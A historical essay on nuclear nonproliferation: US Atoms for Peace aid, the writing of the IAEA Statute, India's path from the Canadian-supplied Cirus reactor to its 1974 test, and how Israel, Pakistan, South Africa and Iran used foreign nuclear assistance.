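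The Arms Control Association recounts that in May 1955 India's Homi Bhabha turned down the standard research-reactor package and asked for a power reactor without what he called "onerous" safeguards. American officials refused to supply one on those terms, but they were less strict about other exports. Earlier that year they had sold India heavy water for a Canadian-designed reactor, and in 1958 the AEC let American companies sell any one country a total of up to 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium without safeguards.

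The evidence that competition weakened safeguards is mixed. Britain and Canada adopted conditions much like the American ones despite competition, but it made every supplier's conditions depend on what the others would do. In 1960 the AEC and the State Department warned that the United States would have to reassess its own safeguards if other suppliers would not apply comparable ones. The Arms Control Association finds that American officials did not enforce their own rules strictly, and competition only partly explains this failure.

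### Writing the IAEA Statute

An international inspectorate could have kept suppliers from undercutting one another. The United States gave the Soviet Union a draft charter for the IAEA on July 29, 1955, according to the *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Soviet diplomats had at first rejected an agency without progress on disarmament, but they joined the negotiations.

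Under the proposal, the agency would approve the design of reactors it assisted, require operating records and send inspectors who could go anywhere relevant at any time. After reprocessing, a country would have to deposit its plutonium with the agency, except for amounts the agency allowed it to keep for a specific peaceful use.

India led the opposition at the New York conference in the autumn of 1956. Bhabha argued that countries had a right to produce and hold the fissile material they needed for civilian power. He feared that the agency could gain control over the economic development of countries that depended on nuclear energy. The rules would also apply mainly to countries that needed help, while those that already had bombs could go on making them without inspection. The Soviet Union and several other countries shared some of these objections.

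The United States kept most of the agency's inspection powers in the Statute but compromised on plutonium. Under the final text, a country could keep the plutonium it needed for research and for reactors it already had or was building, as long as the agency continued to inspect the material. The country had to deposit only the excess with the agency. The conference approved the Statute unanimously on October 26, 1956, and it took effect in July 1957.

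The IAEA's Statute gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" relevant to a project. If a country cheated, the agency could cut off its help, demand its material back and report the country to the United Nations Security Council. But these powers applied only to projects that the agency assisted or that governments chose to place under its safeguards. A country that built its own reactor, or bought one directly from a supplier, did not have to admit the agency's inspectors.

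The agency also competed poorly with direct deals with the United States. American law required the AEC to charge it about as much for fuel as it charged American customers, so the agency could not offer its members lower prices. The uranium surplus removed another reason to use it. Eisenhower's international bank never became an important supplier, as American officials conceded by 1960. They let agreements with Chile, Colombia, Lebanon and Pakistan expire, hoping those countries would turn to the IAEA instead.

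### Euratom's own inspectors

In 1958 the United States made an exception for its European allies. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany had just formed the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. They wanted American-designed power plants totaling 1 million kilowatts, at an estimated cost of up to $350 million. The United States offered to lend up to $135 million, guarantee some fuel costs, and sell Euratom 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 over 20 years, the amount in 5,000 standard research packages.

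Euratom would carry out its own inspections of the material. The United States would help set up the inspection system and had to approve its principles. The two sides would consult regularly and could check the system's effectiveness by scientific methods they both accepted. If Euratom departed from the agreed principles, the United States could end the program. American officials therefore had some control, but they gave up the right to send their own inspectors routinely.

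Sterling Cole, the former chairman of the Joint Committee who now headed the IAEA, thought his agency should do the inspecting. The State Department and the AEC disagreed. They cited long-standing American support for European unity and the six countries' ties to the United States through NATO, and judged IAEA inspection "politically infeasible at this time." They also expected complaints from countries with stricter agreements.

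Euratom's system went beyond self-inspection. By 1960 it was sending teams of three inspectors of different nationalities to plants, so a German inspector might examine a French reactor. A government would have found it harder to deceive these teams than to deceive its own officials. But all six countries belonged to the organization that employed the inspectors, and France was preparing to test a bomb when they negotiated the agreement. The exception also supported India's complaint that the rules depended on who a country's friends were.

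The power program was a disappointment, and only one plant qualified in the first round. By 1959 coal was plentiful in Europe and new discoveries had increased supplies of oil and gas, so utilities were in less of a hurry to build reactors.

### The first inspections

In February 1957, almost two years after NSC 5507/2, the United States had not carried out any inspections under its agreements, though it had not shipped much fuel. By mid-1958 its teams had inspected six reactors, and by October 1960 American safeguards covered 62 facilities in 23 countries, with more than 20,000 kilograms of uranium fuel and 365 tons of heavy water.

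The IAEA took longer because its members had to agree on detailed rules. India's representative led the opposition when the agency's board first formally discussed safeguards in June 1959. At the annual conference in September 1960, India and four other countries proposed a resolution that American officials thought would gut the system. Members rejected it and, by more than two to one, backed a rival resolution from the United States and 14 other countries. The United States offered to open four of its own reactors to the IAEA to show that inspections did not threaten a country's sovereignty.

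The board adopted the rules in January 1961. They covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat and left out reprocessing plants. A natural-uranium reactor at that limit could make about 36 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous running, more than four significant quantities. The board extended the system to larger reactors in 1964 and to reprocessing plants in 1966.

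## India: from the Cirus reactor to the 1974 test

In 1955, Canada agreed to supply the Cirus reactor, which made the plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion. The IAEA did not yet exist, and India never placed the reactor under the agency's safeguards.

Canada supplied Cirus, the reactor that made the plutonium for India's nuclear explosion of May 1974, though people often describe the explosion as a result of American aid under Atoms for Peace. The United States supplied heavy water to run the reactor, trained Indian scientists, and published the chemistry for separating plutonium from used fuel. An American company also sold India the design for a separation plant.

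### A Canadian reactor and an Indian promise

Canada provided Cirus through the Colombo Plan, an aid program begun in 1951 for developing members of the British Commonwealth. Cirus was modeled on NRX, a 40-megawatt reactor in Ontario that ran on natural uranium and heavy water, a combination well suited to making plutonium. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (CCNR, 1996) puts the cost of Cirus at about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million as aid.

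Canada and India signed the agreement on April 28, 1956. According to a summary, *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) adds that the promise also covered the fissile material connected with the reactor. Canada relied on India's word and did not insist on regular inspections.

The Pakistani newspaper Dawn notes that IAEA safeguards did not exist when Canada sold the reactor. But Canada could have asked to send its own inspectors, as the United States had done in its agreement with Israel nine months earlier.

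The agreement also left open who would supply the fuel. Canada provided half of the first load and India made the rest. *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar, 2022), a history based on archives in several countries, reports that by mid-1964 India had replaced the Canadian fuel with its own. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Indian program, then considered the fuel free of Canadian safeguards.

### How much heavy water the United States sold

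Accounts of the heavy-water sale differ. Peter Lavoy, writing for the Arms Control Association, says the United States sold India ten tons for Cirus in February 1955. Sarkar says the sales were ten tons in 1955 and twenty in 1956, and that they were for Zerlina, a smaller Indian reactor.

The Atomic Energy Commission's minutes explain most of this discrepancy. The commissioners had already approved 10 tons when they approved another 11 short tons "for use in an NRX-type reactor," which describes Cirus. *Recap of Meeting No. 1163* (McCool, 1956) dates the second decision to January 11, 1956. The total was 21 short tons, or about 19 metric tons. Lavoy's figure therefore covers only the first batch, and Sarkar's twenty tons for 1956 is probably a rounded total for both.

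The heavy water cost India about $1.18 million, at $28 a pound. According to a State Department telegram, the United States had arranged in April 1954 to buy 230 long tons of thorium nitrate from India for $1.13 million, so the two deals were nearly equal in value.

The Atomic Energy Commission required India to use the heavy water in its research reactor program and keep it within the country. The sales contract came later, on March 16, 1960, so some documents date the sale to 1956 and others to 1960. The contract limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes" and, like the Canadian agreement, relied on India's promise.

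American officials were eager to sell to India and offered heavy water long before there was a reactor to put it in, partly because they expected the Soviet Union and China to compete for India's friendship.

According to the Arms Control Association, the physicist Isidor Rabi warned Gerard Smith, the State Department's adviser on nuclear affairs, in September 1955 that without effective international controls, "even a country like India" would go into the weapons business once it had some plutonium production. Rabi chaired the AEC's main advisory committee. The AEC approved the second batch of heavy water less than four months after his warning.

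Bhabha had said something similar in public. As president of the Geneva conference that August, he told delegates that nuclear power would give many nations fissile material, and that making bombs from it was "but a relatively small step."

### Homi Bhabha's bargaining

Bhabha was a Cambridge-trained physicist and a relative of the Tatas, one of India's richest industrial families. He knew the heads of the British and Canadian reactor laboratories personally. He dealt with several countries at once so that no single supplier could control the Indian program. Bhabha and his colleagues wanted what Sarkar calls "freedom of action," so they chose technology that could serve both civilian and military purposes.

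India had large deposits of thorium, and Bhabha used them to bargain. In 1954 he offered Britain 100 tons of thorium nitrate and, in the same letter, asked for help with a 5-megawatt heavy-water reactor. The British were not keen on the heavy-water reactor, but they gave him drawings and enriched fuel for a 1-megawatt pool reactor. Indian engineers built this reactor, named Apsara, at Trombay, near Bombay, and started it in August 1956.

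Some of Bhabha's requests might have raised suspicions. In January 1955 he asked an American diplomat for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions, or for a joint station to monitor them. Washington was "emphatically not interested." Yet according to the Arms Control Association, American officials never suspected that he was trying to produce weapons.

Bhabha bargained hardest over India's first power station, at Tarapur. The United States insisted on safeguards, while France offered reactors without them. When talks stalled in 1963, Bhabha warned Henry Smyth, author of the Smyth Report and by then the American ambassador to the IAEA, that India might make other arrangements. But Bhabha was short of money, and he told a French minister that he preferred whichever reactor he "did not have to pay for." The United States offered an $80 million loan on easy terms. Bhabha accepted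 American safeguards at Tarapur, and India signed in August 1963.

Historians disagree about why the United States wanted the Tarapur sale. According to Sarkar, earlier histories of the Indian program by George Perkovich and Itty Abraham stress that the United States wanted to promote nuclear power and open a market for American companies. Sarkar argues that the main purpose was to keep India from building a bomb. Tarapur would depend on American enriched fuel, and it would give India a prestigious project before China tested a nuclear weapon. Kennedy administration papers support this argument, since officials discussed Tarapur in those terms. But safeguards at Tarapur did not control the plutonium from Cirus, which had been running since 1960.

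### From reactor fuel to plutonium

At about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, Cirus would make 12 kilograms a year if it ran at its full 40 megawatts for 300 days, or about 7 kilograms if it ran at full power for half the year.

The 1974 device contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, by the usual estimate. Cirus could have made that much in 150 days at full power, or in about ten months if it ran half the time.

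In 1959 Bhabha bought plans from Vitro International, an American company, for a plant to separate the plutonium. Vitro's parent company had begun as Kellex, a Manhattan Project contractor, and in 1952 the AEC had hired it to design a Purex plant at Hanford, where the United States made plutonium for its bombs. According to Sarkar, Bhabha's plans were for the same kind of plant. Edward Durell Stone, the architect of the American embassy in New Delhi, put Bhabha in touch with Vitro and designed the front of the Indian building.

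Indian engineers adapted the plans and built the plant at Trombay, near Cirus. They finished it in February 1964 and processed their first radioactive fuel that May. When it formally opened in January 1965, Bhabha credited it entirely to Indian scientists and engineers. Indians had built it, but its design was adapted from the purchased plans. Because India counted the plant as its own, no outside safeguards applied to it. Sarkar notes that the sale of the plans was legal and caused no controversy at the time.

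State Department analysts noticed in 1964 that India was changing the fuel in Cirus every six months, which was unusually often. Changing the fuel early leaves less time for plutonium-239 to absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, which makes a bomb harder to design. At full power, Cirus would have produced about 7 kilograms of plutonium in six months, roughly enough for one bomb. The analysts acknowledged that research and training could explain the short cycle, but they saw no immediate civilian use for the plutonium.

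Bhabha had a civilian reason for wanting plutonium. In 1958 he published a three-stage plan in which ordinary reactors would make plutonium to fuel breeder reactors, which would lead to reactors running on India's thorium. The plan was ambitious but technically serious, and it gave India a peaceful reason to stockpile plutonium many years before its power stations could use much of it.

### The decisions after China's test

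By the early 1960s American officials expected China to test a bomb soon. In September 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, suggested helping India test a device first, so that a non-communist Asian country would be ahead. Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the idea because it would contradict American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1962 China defeated India in a border war.

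China carried out its first test on October 16, 1964. Eight days later Bhabha said on Indian radio that a stockpile of 50 atomic bombs would cost less than 100 million rupees (about $21 million, or $420,000 per bomb). He had taken this figure from an American paper on the cost of nuclear explosives for civil engineering, but India, unlike the United States, had not already paid for the factories and the research. In January 1965 Bhabha told Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to President Kennedy, that making and testing even a single crude device would cost about $10 million.

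The broadcast embarrassed the prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, who opposed the bomb on moral grounds and because India was poor, though members of his own party wanted it. In a parliamentary debate on November 27, Shastri defeated a motion to build nuclear weapons, but he accepted Bhabha's view that India should develop nuclear devices for peaceful use.

The United States had a program called Plowshare to study whether nuclear explosions could dig harbors and help with mining, and India could say it was doing the same. The CIA saw the Indian project as a political compromise that let opponents of the bomb keep India's public position and let supporters feel they were not losing time. American officials began to worry about what they called the "Plowshare loophole," because a device for digging a harbor would also work as a bomb.

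Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, emphasized the cost of a nuclear arsenal more than Bhabha had, but he would not sign away India's right to one. A British government panel concluded that year that India had almost everything it needed to make a small bomb. The panel estimated that one test would cost about £1 million and noted that India could present the test as peaceful to help avoid accusations of breaking its promise to Canada.

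The Soviet Union also provided some useful knowledge. In late 1968 Sarabhai approved Purnima, a small experimental reactor fueled with plutonium, which Indian physicists based on a Soviet design. They used it to learn how neutrons behave in plutonium and how well different materials reflect them. They needed this information for breeder reactors, but it was equally useful for designing a bomb.

### The American warning of 1970

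Canadian officials were "unsettled" to discover in 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive. Glenn Seaborg, the U.S. AEC chairman, had already told Sarabhai in January 1967 that American officials saw no difference between a peaceful nuclear explosive and a weapon.

By September 1970 the United States was considering a formal warning to India. The State Department (1970) told its embassy in New Delhi by telegram that the United States would not consider it peaceful to use plutonium from Cirus in an explosive, whatever the purpose of the explosion. The United States sent India this warning in writing on November 16. According to the Indian news site Firstpost, the Indian government replied that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but was free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

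Neither the Canadian agreement nor the heavy-water contract defined "peaceful purposes," so India could argue that the phrase allowed explosives, particularly since the United States was promoting nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The American government had sold the heavy water without excluding explosives and had waited a decade to state in writing that the phrase ruled them out.

The American argument was stronger on the facts. A nuclear explosive has to meet the same physical requirements whether it is used to dig a harbor or destroy a city, so a promise that allowed the first use would put no real limit on the second. After 1970 India also knew exactly how the United States understood the contract. Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau gave a similar warning in an October 1971 letter to the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi.

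Gandhi had not yet decided to test. The State Department believed that by early 1971 India had put off a nuclear device indefinitely, according to documents reported in The Assam Tribune. In July, President Richard Nixon announced that he would visit China, and India's cabinet reviewed its nuclear policy a few weeks later. That December, India won a war with US-backed Pakistan. Sarkar finds that India had begun preparing an underground explosion by 1972.

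In January 1972 State Department analysts predicted that India would probably describe any device as peaceful and therefore consistent with its agreements. *Nixon Era and India Nuclear Program 1972- 74* also quotes their view that India's strongest reason to test might be a wish for "the increased status of a nuclear power." American officials tended to explain Indian thinking this way, and Sarkar argues that they paid too little attention to India's fear of China, which by then had hydrogen bombs and missiles.

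### The explosion and its yield

On May 18, 1974, Indian scientists set off the device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. India called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the design work, said that the device had been a bomb and that the test had not been all that peaceful.

Estimates of the 1974 test's yield differ by a factor of three. Indian officials announced 12 kilotons and later raised the figure to 13. P. K. Iyengar, one of the senior physicists, later put it at 8 to 10 kilotons. Foreign analysts working from seismic records usually estimate 4 to 6. Even at the lowest estimate, the plutonium sustained an explosive chain reaction, but if the lower estimates are right, Indian officials overstated the yield.

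The test surprised the United States. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* shows that the CIA had been considering the possibility of an Indian bomb since 1958. But American intelligence agencies gave no warning of the test, and an official review afterward blamed "waffling judgments" and a failure to follow up leads, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

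In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, an American diplomatic cable sent on the day of the test, Schneider (1974) wrote that the plutonium had probably come from Cirus and recognized that India did not accept the American reading of the contract. Schneider also reported that Canadian regulators had thought in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and hide it among processing losses. But Schneider did not think Indian officials had been dishonest about their policy, because they had said publicly that they were studying peaceful explosions and had never said what they would do next.

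### Canada's cutoff and the American legal dispute

Canada reacted more strongly than the United States. It suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it permanently in 1976. The American government responded mildly in public and continued to supply Tarapur. Some American officials tried to leave the blame with Canada by telling a congressional aide that the plutonium was a Canadian problem.

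Others in the government wanted to confront India about the heavy water. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) includes an August 1974 memorandum whose author argued that India had apparently taken "the very course of action" the United States had warned against in 1970, and that other countries would be watching the American response. But he thought Washington should first obtain assurances about Tarapur.

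American lawyers never settled whether India had broken the contract. Officials later told the Senate that a "conclusive answer was not possible," according to Electricity Forum's *United States aims to set aside India reactor controversy*. Cirus had also contained heavy water from India and a third country, and nobody could establish whether American heavy water was in the reactor when it made the plutonium for the test.

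Giving India the benefit of that doubt seems generous. Heavy water from different sources mixes completely, so adding Indian heavy water would have diluted the American supply without removing it. Unless the operators had drained the reactor and refilled it from other sources, some American heavy water was almost certainly still inside. The uncertainty let the United States avoid accusing India of a breach while trying to protect the Tarapur agreement.

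Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) calls India the first country to explode a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes. It argues that India called the test "peaceful" because of the promises it had made.

### Whether India could have done it alone

India could probably have tested several years before it did. Sarkar's documents contain these estimates:

| Source | When India could test |
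|---|---|
| Bhabha, from late 1962 | 12 to 18 months after a decision |
| US National Security Council memo, June 1963 | 1967–68 |
| US policy planners, October 1963 | 1969–70, if India decided in 1964 |
| Indian ambassador to France, June 1974 | Ready since 1967 |

Bhabha exaggerated to win support, and the ambassador was defending his government after the event. But the American estimates also suggest that India could have tested by 1970. Political decisions therefore delayed the test by at least four years, and a short technical delay might not have changed the date.

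If the United States alone had refused to help, Cirus might have started around 1964. India opened its own heavy-water plant at Nangal in 1962, with a capacity of about 14 metric tons a year. At that rate, it would have needed about 16 months to replace the 19 tons from the United States. The American company's plans saved time on the reprocessing plant, but the basic chemistry had been public since 1955. India could have lost four or five years in all and still tested in 1974.

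A Canadian refusal would have mattered more, because India had no design of its own for a large research reactor. France might have supplied a reactor instead, since it was already willing to sell India power reactors without safeguards and both governments opposed strict IAEA rules.

If every supplier had refused, India would have had to design and build a reactor itself. It later did this with Dhruva, a larger heavy-water reactor at Trombay that took more than ten years to build and started up in 1985. At that pace, an Indian reactor begun in 1956 might have been ready in the late 1960s, but a first attempt would probably have taken longer because the engineers who built Dhruva had learned a great deal from Cirus. India would then have needed another year or two to make and separate the plutonium. A first test in the late 1970s or early 1980s seems plausible, about five to ten years after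 the actual one.

Without foreign aid, India might also never have tested. Shastri and his successors were reluctant, and Bhabha could put pressure on them partly because Cirus and the Trombay plant made a bomb look cheap and quick to build. India waited 24 years after 1974 before testing again, so having the plutonium did not make a test inevitable. But the threat from China would still have existed, and it might have persuaded India to start a weapons program openly.

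The Arms Control Association concludes that India's road to nuclear weapons would have been "much rockier" without Atoms for Peace. This is convincing for foreign help as a whole, but American help was the easiest part to replace. The date of the first test also shows only part of what India gained, because Cirus ran until 2010 and, according to Dawn, produced much of the plutonium in India's weapons stockpile.

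## What other recipients did with the technology

India made its first nuclear explosive from plutonium produced in a reactor that Canada had supplied as civilian aid. Israel also used a foreign reactor, but the French officials who supplied it knew it was meant for making weapons. Pakistan and South Africa enriched uranium in their own plants. Iran, Iraq, Taiwan and South Korea are not known to have completed a bomb, though all four did work that could have led to one.

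Civilian aid could help a weapons program by providing bomb material, training people, or giving a government a respectable reason to acquire something else. The table shows the main civilian reactors each country received and where its bomb material came from, or would have come from.

| Country | Civilian research reactors | Actual or likely source of bomb material | Was that source under IAEA inspection? |
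|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | American, 5 MW | French-built reactor and reprocessing plant at Dimona | No |
| Pakistan | American, 5 MW | Enrichment plant using stolen European designs | No |
| South Africa | American, 20 MW | Its own enrichment plant | No |
| Iran | American, 5 MW | Its own enrichment plants, first built with Pakistani designs | Yes, until June 2025 |
| Iraq | Soviet, 5 MW; French, 40 MW (never ran) | Soviet and French reactor fuel | Yes |
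| Taiwan | American, 1 MW; Canadian, 40 MW | The Canadian reactor | Yes |
| South Korea | American, up to 2 MW | French reprocessing plant (never delivered) | It would have been |

The three countries in the table that built bombs all used plants that IAEA inspectors could not enter. A war stopped Iraq, and American pressure stopped Taiwan and South Korea, so inspections do not fully explain why the other countries did not build bombs.

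### Israel's two reactors

The American reactor in Israel is at Soreq, south of Tel Aviv. *Soreq Nuclear Research Center*, a profile by the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes it as a 5-megawatt pool reactor under IAEA safeguards. Like other pool reactors of its size, it makes very little plutonium.

Israel's bomb plutonium came from Dimona, in the Negev desert. The Left Berlin's *Atomic Bond* (2024) recounts that in October 1956, before Israel agreed to attack Egypt alongside France and Britain, the Israeli defense official Shimon Peres insisted that France supply a reactor. After the attack failed politically, the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, reportedly said that France "owed" Israel, according to the Nuclear Museum. A year later Mollet's successor, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, agreed to help build a heavy-water reactor and a reprocessing plant. He signed the letter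 on October 1, 1957, the day he was voted out, and dated it September 30 to make it valid. The Center for Israel Education's *September 30, 1957* says that the agreement described the reactor as peaceful, but both governments privately meant it to help their weapons programs.

Calling the reactor peaceful did not satisfy everyone, so its builders also relied on concealment. French customs officials were told that the reactor tank was part of a desalination plant bound for Latin America, according to *Israel's Nuclear Arsenal* (Jewish Virtual Library). The French air force also flew up to four tons of Norwegian heavy water to Israel, although France had agreed when buying it not to pass it on. Israel bought another 20 tons directly from Norway. In a document published by the National Security Archive, American officials who learned of Dimona in 1960 complained of a "clearly apparent lack of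 candor" in Israel's explanations.

*Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021) estimates how much plutonium the reactor made. It uses design details from the notes of two American inspectors who visited for a day in May 1961, and from what Mordechai Vanunu, a Dimona technician, told the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Running at 39 megawatts for 270 days a year, the original reactor would have made about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than one significant quantity.

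Vanunu had also given the flow rate and plutonium content of the liquid at one stage of reprocessing. Over 242 working days, those figures come to about 21 kilograms of plutonium a year, so the reactor's output had apparently doubled by the late 1970s. To produce that much, the operators would have had to raise its power to at least 70 megawatts. The power increase is uncertain because the cooling towers look unchanged in satellite images, though engineers could have replaced the equipment inside. Glaser and his coauthor put total production by the end of 2020 at 830 ± 100 kilograms, or about 100 significant quantities.

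The Arms Control Association includes Israel among the countries that diverted American nuclear aid to military uses. The evidence that Israel diverted material is weak, since Dimona had its own fuel, heavy water and reprocessing plant. The case that it diverted people and facilities is stronger. NTI cites a declassified Pentagon study reporting that weapons design and fabrication take place at the Soreq center. IAEA safeguards on the American reactor there do not cover scientists' work in the surrounding laboratories.

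### Pakistan's route through Europe

The United States also supplied Pakistan with a 5-megawatt pool reactor, which started up near Islamabad in 1965. Pakistan had turned to the IAEA, as American officials had hoped, and the agency arranged the project and inspected the site. Canada then supplied a much larger heavy-water power reactor at Karachi, also under IAEA safeguards.

Pakistan could have used the Karachi reactor's plutonium if it had been able to reprocess the fuel. In the mid-1970s it ordered a large reprocessing plant from France, saying the plant was for civilian use and promising IAEA inspections. But Pakistan had only one power reactor, which did not need separated plutonium to run. Canada stopped supplying the Karachi reactor in 1976 because Pakistan would not accept stricter safeguards. France withdrew from the reprocessing deal in 1978 under American pressure, after handing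 over many of the plans.

By then Pakistan was working on enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium. From 1972 he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that made reactor fuel. Urenco enriched uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier uranium-238 outward and leave a slightly higher share of uranium-235 near the center. Khan translated secret documents about the centrifuges, copied designs and lists of suppliers, and returned to Pakistan in December 1975.

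Pakistan then bought parts from European companies and built an uninspected enrichment plant at Kahuta. Its agents could buy the parts without claiming they were for a civilian nuclear program. They told a British supplier, for example, that electrical equipment for the centrifuges was for a textile mill. China supplied a bomb design and, by Khan's account, some weapons-grade uranium. Pakistan tested its bombs in May 1998.

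Khan stole the designs for Urenco's civilian centrifuges, which neither Urenco nor the United States had offered as aid. American aid helped Pakistan more through training. Munir Ahmad Khan, who was not related to the metallurgist, studied at the reactor school at Argonne in the 1950s and later worked for the IAEA. From 1972 he ran Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, whose staff mined and processed uranium and worked on a bomb design.

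The Arms Control Association overstates its case if it means that Pakistan made its bombs from American material. Its broader claim, that cheap foreign help let scientists persuade their governments that nuclear work was feasible, fits Pakistan better. Without the reactor and training it received in the 1960s, Pakistan would have had fewer people able to use what A. Q. Khan brought home.

### South Africa's reactor and enrichment plant

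South Africa sold uranium to the United States and Britain, which gave it a strong claim on American help. It signed an agreement for cooperation in 1957 and received a research reactor, SAFARI-1. The reactor started up at Pelindaba, outside Pretoria, in March 1965. At 20 megawatts, it was four times as powerful as the American reactors in Israel and Pakistan, and the United States supplied its highly enriched fuel. American inspectors, and later IAEA inspectors, checked the reactor and its fuel.

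*Atomic Bond* notes that South Africa had the bomb two decades after signing the 1957 agreement, but the uranium for its bombs came from its own Y Plant, not from SAFARI-1. South African engineers developed an enrichment method that spun uranium gas through fixed tubes, possibly drawing on similar West German work. They built the plant at Valindaba, next to Pelindaba, and did not let inspectors in. By the end of 1979 it had made enough highly enriched uranium for a first device, and the government eventually built six bombs.

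Ampie Roux, who headed the South African program, said in the 1970s that the country owed much of its progress to American training. He had a reason to overstate this debt, because the remark tied the United States to a program it was starting to criticize. But many of his senior staff had trained abroad, and working with SAFARI-1 gave them practice in handling nuclear materials. South African scientists began their explosives research in 1971 as a study of peaceful explosions. India used the same justification, which the American Plowshare program had made respectable.

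In the mid-1970s the United States tried to use the reactor's fuel as leverage, and stopped supplying highly enriched uranium in protest at the weapons work and the Y Plant. South African operators responded by cutting the reactor's power to 5 megawatts and running it less. From 1981 they used fuel from the Y Plant, enriched to 45%. Because South Africa had already committed itself to enrichment, the cutoff hurt the civilian program more than the military one, and it gave the Y Plant a civilian customer.

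South Africa dismantled its bombs around 1990 and opened its facilities to the IAEA. Its engineers later used uranium from the bombs as fuel for SAFARI-1.

### Iran's American reactor

Iran signed its agreement with the United States in 1957. The agreement provided for technical help, joint research and the lease of enriched uranium (Nikou 2010, *Iran Primer*). Glick-Unterman concludes from American records that officials wanted to tie Iran to the West against the Soviet Union, and finds little sign that trade was an important motive.

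The United States supplied the Tehran Research Reactor, a 5-megawatt pool reactor, in 1967, along with 5.58 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. According to NTI's *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)*, it also supplied hot cells, the shielded rooms in which operators handle radioactive material by remote control. The first fuel contained about a fifth of a significant quantity. NTI puts the reactor's maximum plutonium output at 600 grams a year, so making 8 kilograms would have taken more than 13 years.

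The shah of Iran wanted a much larger program. He planned 23 power reactors and placed the first orders with West German and French companies, but American pressure kept him from buying enrichment or reprocessing plants, according to The Washington Institute. The United States was still willing to train people, and in 1975 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to teach Iranian engineers at master's level. Ali Akbar Salehi, who earned his doctorate there in 1977, later headed Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. The Islamic Revolution of 1979 drove many specialists abroad, but those who stayed or returned kept their skills.

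#### The undeclared experiments

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to build nuclear weapons, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1974. Some of its later secret work used the American reactor. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) lists what the government admitted after inspectors began asking questions. Between 1988 and 1992, scientists put about 7 kilograms of uranium oxide in the reactor for a project to make medical isotopes. They then processed 3 kilograms of it in shielded boxes and separated a small amount of plutonium.

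This was the kind of cheating at research reactors that inspectors find hardest to catch. The uranium had been exempt from safeguards since 1978, and the isotope project gave Iran a reason to place it in the reactor. In 2005, after inspectors' samples contradicted its earlier account, Iran admitted to further plutonium work in 1995 and 1998 (RFE/RL, 2005). The quantities were far too small for a bomb, but the scientists had practiced the chemistry of reprocessing.

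The same 2003 report describes secret enrichment work, which mattered more. Iran had first told inspectors that its centrifuge program was homegrown and based on published information, but it had bought designs and parts from A. Q. Khan, who was by then selling Pakistan's technology abroad. Inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium, which Iranian officials blamed on contaminated imports. The officials also admitted testing centrifuges with 1.9 kilograms of imported uranium gas and hiding this by claiming that the gas had leaked through faulty valves.

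#### From 20% to 60%

The United States stopped supplying fuel for Iran's American reactor after the revolution. Argentina converted the reactor in 1987 to use uranium enriched to just under 20%, and later supplied 115.8 kilograms of it. By 2009 that fuel was running low, which gave Iran a reason to enrich uranium to a higher level than its power plant needed.

In October 2009 the IAEA proposed that Iran give up most of its low-enriched uranium, which Russia and France would turn into fuel for the Tehran reactor. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tehran Research Reactor*, Iran first agreed to the deal and then rejected it. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20% itself, and two years later it loaded the first fuel it had made into the reactor.

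Iran needed fuel for the reactor, which makes medical isotopes. If the Argentine supply lasted from 1993 to about 2011, the reactor used 6 to 7 kilograms a year. But by early 2014 Iran had made roughly 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly 20%, enough for more than 40 years at that rate. Enriching uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. The Tehran reactor did not need this, since it still used 20% fuel. The EU told the IAEA's board that there was "no credible civilian justification" for Iran's stockpile of 60% enriched uranium (EEAS, *EU statement agenda item 5d*).

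#### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On June 13, 2025, Israel began 12 days of attacks on Iran, including on several nuclear sites, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than 10 significant quantities and about 50 times the amount in the first American fuel load. Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* likewise estimates that the stockpile would be enough for about 10 bombs if Iran enriched it to 90%.

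The strikes did not affect the American reactor in Tehran. It contributes nothing to enrichment, and Deccan Herald's *How the United States helped create Iran's nuclear program* calls its importance mainly symbolic.

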